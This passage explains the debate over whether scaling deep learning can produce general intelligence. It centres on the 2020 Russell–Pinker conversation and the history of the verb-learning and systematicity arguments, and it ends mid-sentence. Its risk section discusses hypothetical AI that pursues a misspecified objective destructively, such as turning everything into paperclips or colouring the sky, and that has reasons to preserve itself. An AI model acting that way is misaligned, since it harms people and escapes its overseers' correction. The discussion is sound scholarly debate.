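# Can scaling up deep learning yield general intelligence? The Russell–Pinker exchange and the dispute over reasoning, symbols and few-shot learning

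## What scaling, symbols and general intelligence mean

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers train many-layered neural networks on data instead of writing by hand what a program should do. It has dominated the field since about 2012. Over that time, researchers have built networks with more adjustable numbers and trained them on more data with more computation. They call this scaling. They disagree about whether scaling could produce general intelligence, the broad competence that people have and that the programs of earlier decades lacked.

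The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the psychologist Steven Pinker had a well-known exchange on the question in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). They disagreed about the dangers of advanced AI but agreed that scaling up deep learning would not by itself produce general intelligence. A widely read summary gave their reasons as the need for reasoning, symbol manipulation and few-shot learning. People on both sides of the scaling debate have since used these terms, especially "scaling", in more than one sense.

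### Networks and training

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products, applies a small fixed transformation and passes on the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network, where the first layers might come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features through training, which changes only the weights, and no programmer picks them.

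In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with its correct output, called the label. Suppose the input is a photograph of a cat and the untrained network gives "cat" a probability of 30 per cent. A loss function turns the gap between that output and the label into a single number, which is larger for worse answers. Gradient descent works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to w, and η is a small step size. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights together, even in very large networks. The process repeats with more photographs until the network also does well on photographs outside the training set. In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) points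 out that this procedure is local, in that it scores single input–output pairs and never a whole hypothesis about what makes something a cat.

A language model is trained by the same procedure, but the labels come from the text itself. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the label is the token that actually follows. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the usual loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If it had given 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.1. Because nobody has to label the text by hand, a large part of the internet can serve as training data. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends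 it, and runs the network again. Rothschild considers it one of the more startling discoveries in deep learning that training a network to predict the next token produces systems that can translate, summarise and hold a conversation.

Training and use are separate phases. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model uses them to produce every answer, however long. Gradient descent is slow and works by small corrections, but a network trained this way isn't necessarily limited to slow, associative processing.

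### Symbols, variables and examples

In this debate, a symbol is a discrete item that a system handles according to rules, and a variable is a place in a rule that any symbol of the right kind can fill. In the rule "add -ed to any verb", "verb" is the variable. Someone who knows the rule can apply it to a verb nobody has used before, whatever it sounds like. If "to zhlorf" entered the language, its past tense would be "zhlorfed".

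A learner that works only by similarity can learn "walk, walked" and "talk, talked" and then produce "balked", because "balk" sounds like both. It has no ending for "zhlorf", which sounds like no word it has learned. But it gets some irregular verbs right where the rule fails. From "sing, sang" and "ring, rang" it gets "sprang" for "spring", though it also gets "brang" for "bring", as some children do. Plurals and past tenses were the test case in a dispute of the late 1980s and 1990s, in which Pinker and several collaborators, among them the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argued that networks which only associate features with features could not manage even these.

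In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun explain how deep learning uses similarity to recognize objects. Training places images in a kind of space where the chairs cluster together, and a new object counts as a chair if it lands near the cluster. This is useful because nobody could write down a rule for what a chair looks like. Similarity is poorly suited to arithmetic, though. The expressions (3−2)−1 and 3−(2−1) look almost the same, but the first equals 0 and the second equals 2, and getting them right means carrying out the right steps in the right order. Symbolic AI, the approach with which the field began, had the opposite problem. Its programs handled logic and algebra exactly, but its programmers never managed to write enough rules for an ambiguous world.

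A network trained on enough verbs might come to treat them all alike, including "zhlorf", and would then behave as if it had the rule, so rules may not be exclusive to symbolic programs. Browning and LeCun write that everyone working in deep learning accepts that human-like AI needs symbol manipulation, and that the disagreement is over whether designers must build it in or a network can learn it.

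Few-shot learning means learning a new concept or task from one or a few examples. This is difficult because one example fits far too many hypotheses. If someone sees a single photograph labelled "okapi", the word might mean the animal, the striped legs, or the pen the animal is standing in. A learner who settles on the animal must already have had some grounds for dropping the rest. Such grounds are usually called prior knowledge, which covers anything, innate or learned earlier, that narrows the hypotheses a learner considers. With language models, a user can put the examples into the prompt, and the model then does the new task with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

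A working definition of general intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines human-level general intelligence as performing as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Other definitions are much stricter.

### Three claims that share the word "scaling"

In its narrowest sense, "scaling is enough" means that more pretraining of the same kind of network is enough for general intelligence (the pretraining-only claim). The network, the text and the computation all grow, while the task stays next-token prediction. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents a set of puzzle-like tests for AI, treats this "pretraining scaling" as the dominant approach to general intelligence from 2019 to 2024, when benchmark scores kept rising with no further change of architecture. The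 paper distinguishes it from a later kind of scaling, in which a trained model spends more computation on each question, for instance by writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its answer. Gains from this later kind are not evidence for the pretraining-only claim, although people often cite them as such.

Even the meaning of "training-time scaling" has become less clear. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses the term for a method that trains on ordinary pretraining text but replaces next-token prediction with trial and error.

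The general-methods claim is much broader. It holds that learning and search with ever more computation are enough, with no hand-built symbols or knowledge. Its standard text is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own actions. Sutton finds much the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build in what they know about the problem, which helps for a while, and then a plainer method with far more computation overtakes theirs. The chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of the game. Sutton advises researchers to build in only the methods that let a system make its own discoveries.

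That advice is not specific to language models. In a 2025 interview that Rothschild quotes, Sutton said that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature", which suggests he does not think next-token prediction is enough.

One fair objection to the general-methods claim as Sutton states it is that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, as Genewein and colleagues observe. Capability gains have come from making search more efficient, with better prior assumptions, heuristics and learned estimates of how promising a position is. Sutton's own example of modern vision also includes some built-in knowledge, because those networks keep convolution, a human-designed method that applies the same feature detectors at every place in the picture. Built-in knowledge is therefore a matter of degree, and it is more useful to ask how much of a given system's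 knowledge came from its designers and how much from training.

The hybrid claim is that general intelligence needs explicit symbolic parts or built-in knowledge as well as neural networks. Marcus has argued for this for decades and now calls it "neurosymbolic AI". In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes the approach as a starting point, not a panacea, and grants that the hybrid system he praises there was purpose-built. A single hybrid system that performs poorly, or performs well only on a narrow task, is therefore weak evidence about whether he is right.

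The three claims are logically related. If pretraining alone were enough, general methods would be enough too, since pretraining is one of them. If pretraining alone failed, the general-methods claim could still be true, because some other form of learning might fill the gap. The failure would therefore be weak support at best for the hybrid claim. Browning and LeCun take roughly this middle position. They reject the idea that scaling up alone can produce human-like intelligence, but they also doubt that a symbolic module needs to be built in.

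An example shows why it matters to distinguish these claims. Suppose a pretrained language model often gets 4,817 × 3,926 wrong. Engineers connect it to a calculator program that runs whenever the model's output contains a request in an agreed format. The model then attempts thousands of such problems, and the engineers reward the attempts that end in the right answer, so training makes the tokens in those attempts more probable. After enough rounds, the model writes out its steps, sends the multiplication to the calculator, and returns the correct answer, 18,911,542.

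Scaling looks like a failure here on the pretraining-only claim, because the model could not do the sums reliably until it had a different kind of training and an outside tool. A defender may reply that a larger pretrained model would have managed without either. On the general-methods claim, the system looks like a success, because the network learned by trial and error when to break a problem into steps and when to use the calculator. The calculator is part of its surroundings, as it is for an accountant. A supporter of the hybrid claim will argue that the system is reliable because the multiplication happens in the calculator, a hand-written program that applies rules to variables.

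A real example is the robot hand that OpenAI presented in October 2019, which solved a Rubik's Cube by combining reinforcement learning with Kociemba's algorithm, a hand-written procedure for finding the moves. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an account of that year's arguments, Marcus objected that Kociemba's algorithm, not deep learning, had computed the solution, and others answered that the robot could have learned that part with further training. Both claims may well be true, which makes the cube a good example of why demonstrations seldom settle the debate. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, finds that most of the debate since has relied on "assertion and isolated demonstration".

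### What existed in early 2020

When Russell and Pinker spoke, deep learning's most prominent success was still image recognition, where it had beaten all competitors in 2012. It had also improved speech recognition and machine translation. Most people encountered AI through voice assistants such as Siri and Cortana, and often joked about their misunderstandings. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined networks that had learned to judge positions with a search procedure that its designers had written, so the calculator puzzle applies to it as well.

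The best-known language model was GPT-2, from February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, chiefly weights) and was trained on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and the data. On Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to ("The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?"), GPT-2 got a record 70.7 per cent right, while people got 92 per cent or more. It wrote reasonable passages on familiar topics about half the time, and its known failures included describing fires burning under water. OpenAI expected more computation and data to improve the scores further, but this was still a hypothesis in 2019. GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger,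 did not appear until the last days of May 2020. By 2026, leading systems could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that had by then translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

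## What Russell and Pinker said in 2020

Stuart Russell and Steven Pinker agreed about scaling but disagreed about risk. The Future of Life Institute published their conversation on 15 June 2020 as an episode of its AI Alignment Podcast, hosted by Lucas Perry. People often date it to 2019, probably because Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October of that year. In the recording, which runs for almost two hours, Russell and Pinker spent about half an hour comparing AI with the human mind and hardly disagreed. They then spent about forty minutes on whether superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could threaten humanity's existence, and agreed on little except that extinction was unlikely.

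### What they both found missing

Russell began by complaining that researchers in his own field cited almost nothing from before 2012 in their deep learning papers, and sometimes proposed that future research look into "reasoning or knowledge", as if nobody had thought of it. He said students wanted to skip the general AI course and go straight to deep learning. This also galled Pinker, who had spent years arguing about the limits of an earlier generation of neural networks.

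To Russell, deep learning was one technology within machine learning, which was itself only one part of AI, alongside planning, reasoning and knowledge representation. He granted that most people would not have expected anyone to train a network a thousand layers deep and 20,000 units wide. But he thought deep learning was no more the whole of AI than group theory is the whole of mathematics, and by itself it did not seem to have what general intelligence requires. Deep learning systems, he said, "in a real sense don't know things". A person can read a book and use it to design a radio telescope, and no network could. He had given a simpler example that spring in another podcast interview, Sean Carroll's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. A network trained on millions of animal photographs can name the animal in a new one, but it has no way to tell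 which of these animals could pick up a suitcase.

Pinker agreed completely, and added that in some ways the field had already hit the wall. He said that asking Google or Siri for "digital music players without a camera" brought up a long list of music players with discussions of their cameras, and asking for nearby fast food other than McDonald's brought up the nearest McDonald's. He attributed these failures to the systems associating individual words, with a shallow grasp of syntax and no accumulated knowledge of who did what to whom.

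The failures were real, but they are weak evidence about scaling. A consumer product can fail because of how its makers built it, so its failure doesn't show what a network a hundred times larger would do. Neither man mentioned GPT-2, OpenAI's scaled-up language model from the year before.

Russell's best-known remark came out of a comparison with AlphaGo. He thought the program's judgement of positions might resemble human perception. But its search runs through sequences of forty or fifty moves, then plays random games from there to see who wins. People instead think about groups of stones and territory, consider trading one for another, and reason backwards from their goals.

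People use a mixture of mental abilities, and move between them fluently, because the world is too complicated for anything else. An agent with unlimited computation could treat the whole universe as one decision problem, solve it, take the first step, observe the result and solve everything again, roughly once a millisecond if it had muscles to control. Russell said AI researchers were very far from understanding how people do this, so his response to plans to scale up deep learning by "another three orders of magnitude" (a factor of a thousand) and overtake human intelligence was "I just smile."

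This argument gives good grounds for thinking that intelligence needs efficient shortcuts, but it doesn't show that researchers must understand the shortcuts before a network can learn them. Networks had learned to recognise chairs even though nobody could write down what a chair looks like.

The more specific obstacle Russell had in mind was planning at several levels at once. He told Carroll that if each of the fifty moves AlphaGo looks ahead were a command to a muscle, the program would be looking about a tenth of a second ahead. Getting a PhD takes around a trillion such commands. People can plan one because they have ideas of activities at many levels, from doing a PhD to taking a course, reading a book and eventually typing a letter. Planning programs could already use a hierarchy like this if a person wrote it out for them, but Russell thought one of the big missing pieces was how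 a machine could invent its own. He told Perry that AI in general lacked this ability, including the parts unrelated to deep learning. So by his account, adding existing symbolic methods to a network would not be enough either.

Russell and Pinker also both complained about how much data deep learning needed. A child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture, whereas networks of the time needed thousands of examples or more. As Russell understood it, the field planned to collect billions or trillions of examples for harder tasks, such as writing an email to ask for a job. At the extreme, a system would use supervised learning on the entire video record of a life to learn what to do next. Russell said the universe "just doesn't contain enough data" for that.

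Pinker applied the point to the problems that people hope a superintelligence will solve. Training a network to cure cancer, as others had been trained to label photographs, would require data on perhaps 60 million other diseases and their cures. No such dataset exists for cancer, global warming or peace in the Middle East. He had made a similar argument in *Steven Pinker*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from soon after his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), saying that the "sheer size of a neural network is not enough" to give it structure and knowledge.

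These arguments are strongest against supervised learning in which each example pairs a problem with its solution, and apply less directly to next-token prediction. A language model learns from text that people wrote for their own purposes, so training it doesn't require 60 million examples of diseases paired with their cures. It might still learn nothing that helps with cancer, but Pinker would need a further argument to show that.

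Neither man thought general intelligence was beyond machines. Pinker told Lex Fridman that a suitably engineered network might achieve it, since people are neural networks too, engineered by natural selection. Russell wanted researchers to combine deep learning with logic, probability and the rest of AI. He told Carroll that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also expected deep learning to reach its limits and the field to return to symbolic techniques.

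This is a mild version of the hybrid claim. Russell did not want people to type in facts by hand. He told Carroll that earlier attempts to build large stores of common sense that way had not proved very useful, and he told Perry that assistants would have to acquire their knowledge through language. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton criticized researchers who build in what they know, so his criticism applies less to Russell's position than one might expect.

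### Forecasts that can be checked

Pinker was wary of prediction. He said that even Philip Tetlock's superforecasters, who have the best measured record, do about as well as chance when they forecast more than five years ahead. Russell agreed that the general record was dismal, but he still made several forecasts.

- Deep learning would probably have another decade of progress without further major conceptual advances, as researchers came to understand it better and found new applications. If they didn't bring back AI's other ideas, it would then hit a wall. The decade ends around 2030, so it's too early to score this. It may be hard to score even then, because people will disagree about which new training methods count as conceptual advances.
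- Machines would come to understand language "at least in a simplified sense" during the 2020s. Russell expected this to come from deep learning combined with symbolic methods and probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a model of an uncertain situation as a program. He was right about the date, to judge by the law and medical exams that leading systems were passing by 2026. He looks wrong about the method. Those systems are language models that start from next-token prediction, and where they have symbolic help, it is usually an outside tool such as a calculator, which isn't how they make sense of a sentence.
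- There would never be enough data to learn human behaviour as a direct mapping from everything a person has perceived to what they do next. Nobody has tried this with a lifetime of video, so the claim stands in its full form. His smaller example has not held up. Language models write job applications perfectly well, and they learned to do so from a very large amount of text, much as Russell feared the field would attempt.

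Pinker's claim that deep learning had in some ways already hit a wall by 2020 has held up worst. Answering law exam questions requires keeping track of exceptions far more complicated than "without a camera".

### The argument about risk

By 2020 Russell and Pinker had been disagreeing in print about the risks of AI for more than five years. In *The Myth Of AI*, an essay for the website Edge, Jaron Lanier (2014) described the fear of machines taking over as religious thinking inside a technical field. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had recently voiced that fear, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*. Pinker and Russell both sent comments on the essay. Russell argued that the serious worry was about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of an objective that leaves out something people care about, not about machines becoming conscious or evil.

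In his answer to Edge's 2015 question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, Pinker wrote that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He returned to the subject in *Enlightenment Now*, which Popular Science excerpted as *We're told to fear robots*, and in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter for *Possible Minds* (2019). In that chapter he argued that the scenarios are self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it.

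Russell answered the sceptics in a chapter of *Human Compatible* called "The Not-So-Great AI Debate" and adapted it as a magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. The reviewer in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) thought the chapter was the highlight of the book. Both Russell and Pinker had already argued their cases when Perry asked them about existential risk.

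#### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Pinker said that in much of what people wrote about superintelligence, one could replace the word with "magic" and lose nothing. He did not believe that intelligence was a single power that humans have more of than squirrels, and that future machines would have more of than humans. In his 2019 chapter, he had described intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue a particular goal in a particular domain.

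Russell granted that there is no single scale of intelligence. He said chimpanzees have better short-term memory for digits than people do, but have gained little from it. He proposed thinking about generality in a different way, by taking a problem that machines already solve better than people and removing the simplifications one at a time. In Go, the whole board is visible, the rules are known, and a game lasts a couple of hundred moves, with a couple of hundred legal options at each turn. In the real world, much is hidden, the rules have to be learned, and a plan that spans years involves trillions of muscle movements. If researchers could remove each restriction and keep the same quality of decision, they would have machines that plan better than generals and chief executives. Russell called this conceivable but did not go so far as to call it plausible.

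This argument answers the charge of incoherence fairly well, since it doesn't depend on a single scale. But it gives little indication of how hard each step would be. If Pinker is right that every domain needs its own knowledge, someone who removes a restriction may still face years of slow learning.

#### One goal or many

The longest part of the argument concerned a machine that does what its makers asked and causes a disaster in the process. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Pinker replied that engineers don't build things with a single goal. A car's designers want it to go fast, but they also install brakes, a steering wheel and a muffler. He said a machine that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

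Russell called the number of goals a red herring, because a machine with several goals must still be able to weigh them against each other, which amounts to having a single ranking of possible futures. If the ranking omits something, protecting it does not improve a future's rank, and using it up often does. Suppose a planner divides a budget B among n items, and its score f(x₁, …, x_k) rises with spending on the first k items and does not depend on the rest. Money spent on the rest could have raised the score, so the best plan gives them nothing. A designer can add them to the score, but the same problem remains for anything else nobody thought of. Russell's example was the colour of the sky, which appears on no list of human values, though people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

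Pinker objected that the alarming stories all involve single goals, which was true but did not answer Russell's argument. He gave a better answer in passing when he said that people could build tools for specific problems, and need not build anything that ranks all possible futures and is free to pursue the best one by any means. Russell's budget argument shows that a list of goals will be incomplete. The damage this causes depends on how much the machine controls, and Pinker expected designers to be sensible about that.

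He also held that understanding what people mean is part of intelligence, so a machine able to cure cancer would know not to kill the patients. This is hard to reconcile with a view he shared with Russell, that intelligence and goals are separate. If they are, a machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue what they had specified. Russell, naming Pinker, told Carroll that he saw no reason why an intelligent system should benefit humans rather than, say, Antarctic krill, unless somebody designs it to. That was a little unfair to Pinker, who was confident largely because he trusted the people designing the systems.

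#### Testing

Pinker thought engineers should "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything, and he generally trusted them to do so. Russell reminded him of Intel's Pentium chip. Intel ran its arithmetic circuits through billions of test cases and still missed a bug in division (Russell said multiplication). A mathematical proof of correctness would have exposed the error, because arithmetic has well-defined right answers. To test an AI that acts in the world, engineers would have to simulate the world and every way the system might use it.

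Russell also described an exchange with Yann LeCun on Facebook. LeCun had written that only someone extremely stupid would put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it globally. Russell asked about optimising for clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the wrong objective. The story supports Russell, because a large company did deploy a bad objective to an enormous number of people, but also Pinker, because the company noticed and changed it.

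Pinker then used Russell's point against him. If human reactions are too chaotic for engineers to foresee everything a machine might do, the machine could not foresee them either, and would have to learn by experiment, at the speed of real events. This is a good argument against a machine that knows nearly everything, and Russell accepted that some of the imagined powers were nonsense. But his argument required only a machine that plans better than its opponents. He borrowed an example from the inventor Danny Hillis, who compares the fossil fuel industry to an algorithm that maximises profit, ignores the damage and has so far outwitted everyone who tried to stop it. Pinker offered the simpler explanation that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the harm.

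#### When, and how much to worry now

Russell was "reasonably confident" that superintelligent AI would exist by the end of the century. He said this made him more cautious than most experts. By his account, most expected it around the middle of the century, and many researchers in China expected it within about twenty years.

Pinker gave no date. He objected to the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else because the loss would be so vast. By that logic, he said, people should prepare for the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed toxic killer gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was wise. Pinker's practical concern was that people have a limited "worry budget", and that clever people were using it on AI when they were needed more on climate change, pandemics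 and nuclear war.

Pinker and Russell drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker thought exaggerated fear had deprived the world of a clean source of energy. Russell thought the industry had lost public support by insisting that nothing could go wrong until accidents happened.

### Why the same premise led them apart

Both men believed that scaling up deep learning would not produce general intelligence. Pinker took this as a reason for calm. He thought that the methods behind the recent successes would not lead to sudden leaps, and that AI would keep advancing in increments, like any other technology. People would find and correct the faults in each one. In his 2015 answer for Edge, he had called progress "hype-defyingly slow" and expected "plenty of time for feedback".

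Russell thought the premise affected little besides when human-level AI would arrive. He told Carroll that about half a dozen major breakthroughs were still needed, and he expected them to come because so much money and talent had entered the field. In his view, the danger came from building machines to maximise a fixed objective, an approach that is older than deep learning and also used in economics, statistics and control theory. A method that overcame every limit of neural networks would make this approach more dangerous. He thought work on a remedy had to begin early because his own proposal, machines that know they are uncertain about what people want, still had unsolved problems. One is that a machine's actions can change people's preferences, and nobody knows which changes are acceptable.

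So Pinker needed a second premise, that nothing else would produce general intelligence quickly, and their shared criticism of deep learning doesn't establish it. The criticism may even count against it, because people can watch models grow and plan for the next size, but they can't predict when someone will have a missing idea. Russell had emphasized this in his 2014 comment for Edge, using an example from nuclear physics. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

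Russell's conclusion doesn't depend on the premise he shared with Pinker, that scale isn't enough. If scale had been enough, Russell would have had the same worry and less time to deal with it. Pinker could still have appealed to the good sense of engineers, but he could not have argued from slow progress.

### How the conversation became a debate about scaling

Rohin Shah summarised the episode in number 104 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on making AI do what people intend. He wrote that Russell and Pinker both criticised the idea that larger versions of existing models would be enough for general intelligence. The reasons he gave were "reasoning, symbol manipulation, and few-shot learning", which the models of the day largely lacked. Many more people have probably read that sentence than the transcript, and its three terms have become the usual account of what the two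 men thought was missing.

Shah's summary is fair but tidier than the conversation, in which neither man gave such a list. Reasoning came up in Russell's opening complaint and in his remarks on Go. Pinker raised symbols early, and Russell later defended them with the example of Go's rules, which apply the same way at every point on the board. The few-shot point was Russell's. Shah left out planning in layers and what Russell called probably the most crucial defect, the lack of prior knowledge that a system could bring to a new problem. A model could therefore do all three things on Shah's list and still fall short of what Russell asked for.

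Shah discussed scaling and risk separately and wrote mostly about risk. He sided with Russell on risk and regretted that Pinker never addressed the point about multiple goals, which he considered a major crux. In the comments under the newsletter, one reader referred to "the Russell / Pinker debate" and accused Pinker of attacking a caricature. Another objected to the sentence about scaling, arguing that GPT-3, then about three weeks old, already did all three things in a rudimentary way.

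A commenter in a later forum thread, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, also called the podcast a debate. Another commenter suggested that Pinker might never have read about two standard ideas in the literature on AI risk: that intelligence and goals are independent, and that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. Pinker had discussed both with Russell in 2020. He accepted the first, calling it a "fancy-schmancy" restatement of David Hume. He rejected the second, using the examples of an iPhone, which does nothing to stop its owner dropping it into a toilet, and a bee, which dies when it stings.

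## The case that symbols and prior knowledge are needed

Pinker's doubts about neural networks date from an argument about English verbs. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a small network that had learned to turn verb stems into past tenses. They took it as evidence that children may not learn rules of grammar. Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied with more than a hundred pages of criticism in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), connectionism being the usual name for neural network research at the time. The critique put many linguists off neural networks for decades, and Marcus still draws on it.

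### A network that learned verbs

Rumelhart and McClelland's network had a layer of input units, a layer of output units and no layers in between. Each unit could only be on or off, so Rumelhart and McClelland had to describe a word as an unordered set of properties, for which they used overlapping triples of sounds. "Strip" became #st, str, tri, rip and ip#, where # marks the edge of the word. To keep the network small, and to let it treat similar sounds alike, they then replaced the sounds in each triple with features such as "vowel" or "unvoiced". This left 460 input units and 460 output units, with every input connected to every output, for a total of 211,600 connections.

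In training, the network received a verb stem and turned on some of its output units, and a program compared these with the correct past tense. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the program slightly raised the weights from the active inputs and lowered the unit's threshold, and it did the reverse if a unit was wrongly on. After about 200 passes through 420 verbs, a single set of weights turned "look" into "looked", "hit" into "hit" and "go" into "went", though no unit stood for a word, an ending or a rule. For a time, the network also made errors like "bringed", as children do. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not "figure out what the rules are, nor even that there are rules".

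Pinker and Prince called the model a tour de force but thought it was wrong about children. They examined its output for 72 regular verbs outside its training set. It gave no answer for six and a form no adult would say for 14 more, such as "squakt" for "squat", "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "typeded" for "type". It had been trained on 336 other regular verbs, yet it failed on 28 per cent of the new ones, which are the easiest part of the system.

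Some of the faults came from the triples. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight), which contain exactly the same triples, so the network could not have told them apart. The network also received only sounds, so it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. The childlike errors depended on the order of training, because Rumelhart and McClelland started with irregular verbs and then added many regular ones, whereas children hear a steady mixture.

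More generally, they argued that the network failed because it had no variable for a verb stem and could learn only responses to particular sounds. When a new verb contained few of the sounds it had learned, or sounds associated with conflicting endings, the network produced a garbled output or no clear output.

Pinker's alternative combines a rule with a memory. The rule, Past(x) = x + "-ed", applies to any verb. The memory holds irregular forms such as "went", and retrieving one blocks the rule. Irregular verbs come in families whose patterns people occasionally extend to other verbs, so the memory must be more than a list. Sandeep Prasada and Pinker, in *Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* (1993), mention children who say "bote" for "bit". An associative network could be a good model of this memory, which makes Pinker's theory a kind of hybrid.

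The best evidence for a separate past-tense rule comes from regular verbs that sound irregular. In the 1920s Americans began to say "joy-rided" and "broadcasted", although "ride" and "cast" should have suggested "joy-rode" and "broadcast". Pinker and Prince explain that speakers had made these verbs from nouns. A noun has no irregular past tense in memory, so the rule applies. A learner that relies on sound alone would get such words wrong.

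Connectionists rejected the division. McClelland and Patterson defended a single system in a later exchange, arguing partly that many irregular verbs are half regular. "Kept" and "told" change their vowels, but they also end in a "t" or "d", as regular past tenses do. One network can use what the two kinds of verb have in common, whereas under a strict division the similarity has to be an accident.

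In a public reply to questions from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince said they had never claimed that networks were in principle unable to learn the past tense. They wanted to know how people learn it. In a letter that September, Prince and Pinker (1988) added that connectionists had to choose between a specific kind of network, which makes interesting predictions that could turn out to be false, and a network that can learn anything. They argued that the second kind explains nothing by itself, because the explanation lies in whatever rules it happens to implement.

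This is a reasonable claim about psychology, but it matters less to the dispute over scaling, which is about whether anyone has to build the rules in.

### John loves Mary

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument based on what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A tourist with a phrasebook might be able to say only one of these sentences, but any fluent speaker can say both.

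Symbols explain this easily. If the thought consists of the parts "John", "loves" and "Mary", with one place for the lover and another for the loved, then a mind that can fill the places one way can fill them the other way. But a network could have one unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". Nothing about networks in general rules this out, so a connectionist has to treat systematicity as a coincidence. The connectionist could reply that some networks do have such parts and places, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that such a network would only be the hardware running a symbol system.

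The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the best-known reply, a way for a network to store who does what without separate symbols. Let John be the vector (1, 0) and Mary be (0, 1). If the network simply adds the two, both sentences come out as (1, 1). Smolensky first multiplies each person by a vector for the role. Let the lover's role be (1, 0) and the loved one's (0, 1), and multiply every number in the person's vector by every number in the role's. Each product is a two-by-two grid, and the sum of the two grids represents the sentence:

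- "John loves Mary" has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- "Mary loves John" has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

To find the lover, the network multiplies the grid by the lover's role. For the second sentence this gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary. The same procedure works for any person in any role, even when the vectors are long and every unit takes part in representing everything.

Fodor and a colleague, Brian McLaughlin, answered that the scheme either copies a symbol system or has no real parts that could affect its behavior. But symbols alone don't explain why people are systematic either, since a programmer can easily write a symbolic program with a rule for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John." Fodor and Pylyshyn have to add that the mind's rules are general, and a connectionist can add a similar assumption about what networks learn. The argument therefore doesn't settle much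 without experiments, but it did identify a good test, which is whether a trained network can handle familiar parts in new combinations. When Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran this test in 2017, the recurrent networks of the time failed badly.

### Copying numbers

In 1997 Marcus trained small neural networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, so they only had to copy their input. Each number was in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, so that 12 was 1100 and 15 was 1111. Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers. They correctly copied these and other even numbers that were not in the training set, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network typically answered 14. Marcus described the experiment again in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) because he thought the problem remained.

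All even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit learned from every example to stay off, whatever the other units were doing. It had its own weights, so what the other output units had learned about copying did not carry over to it. The last input unit was also always at 0. In gradient descent, the change to a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from, so this unit's outgoing weights never moved from their random starting values.

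Marcus describes the training examples as occupying a region of the space of possible inputs. His networks could fill gaps within that region but not go beyond it. He tried more hidden units, more layers, and training on odd numbers beforehand in a different task, but none of these helped.

The result holds for fully connected networks that have a separate unit for each digit, learn by backpropagation, and never see a 1 in the last place. It doesn't hold for all neural networks:

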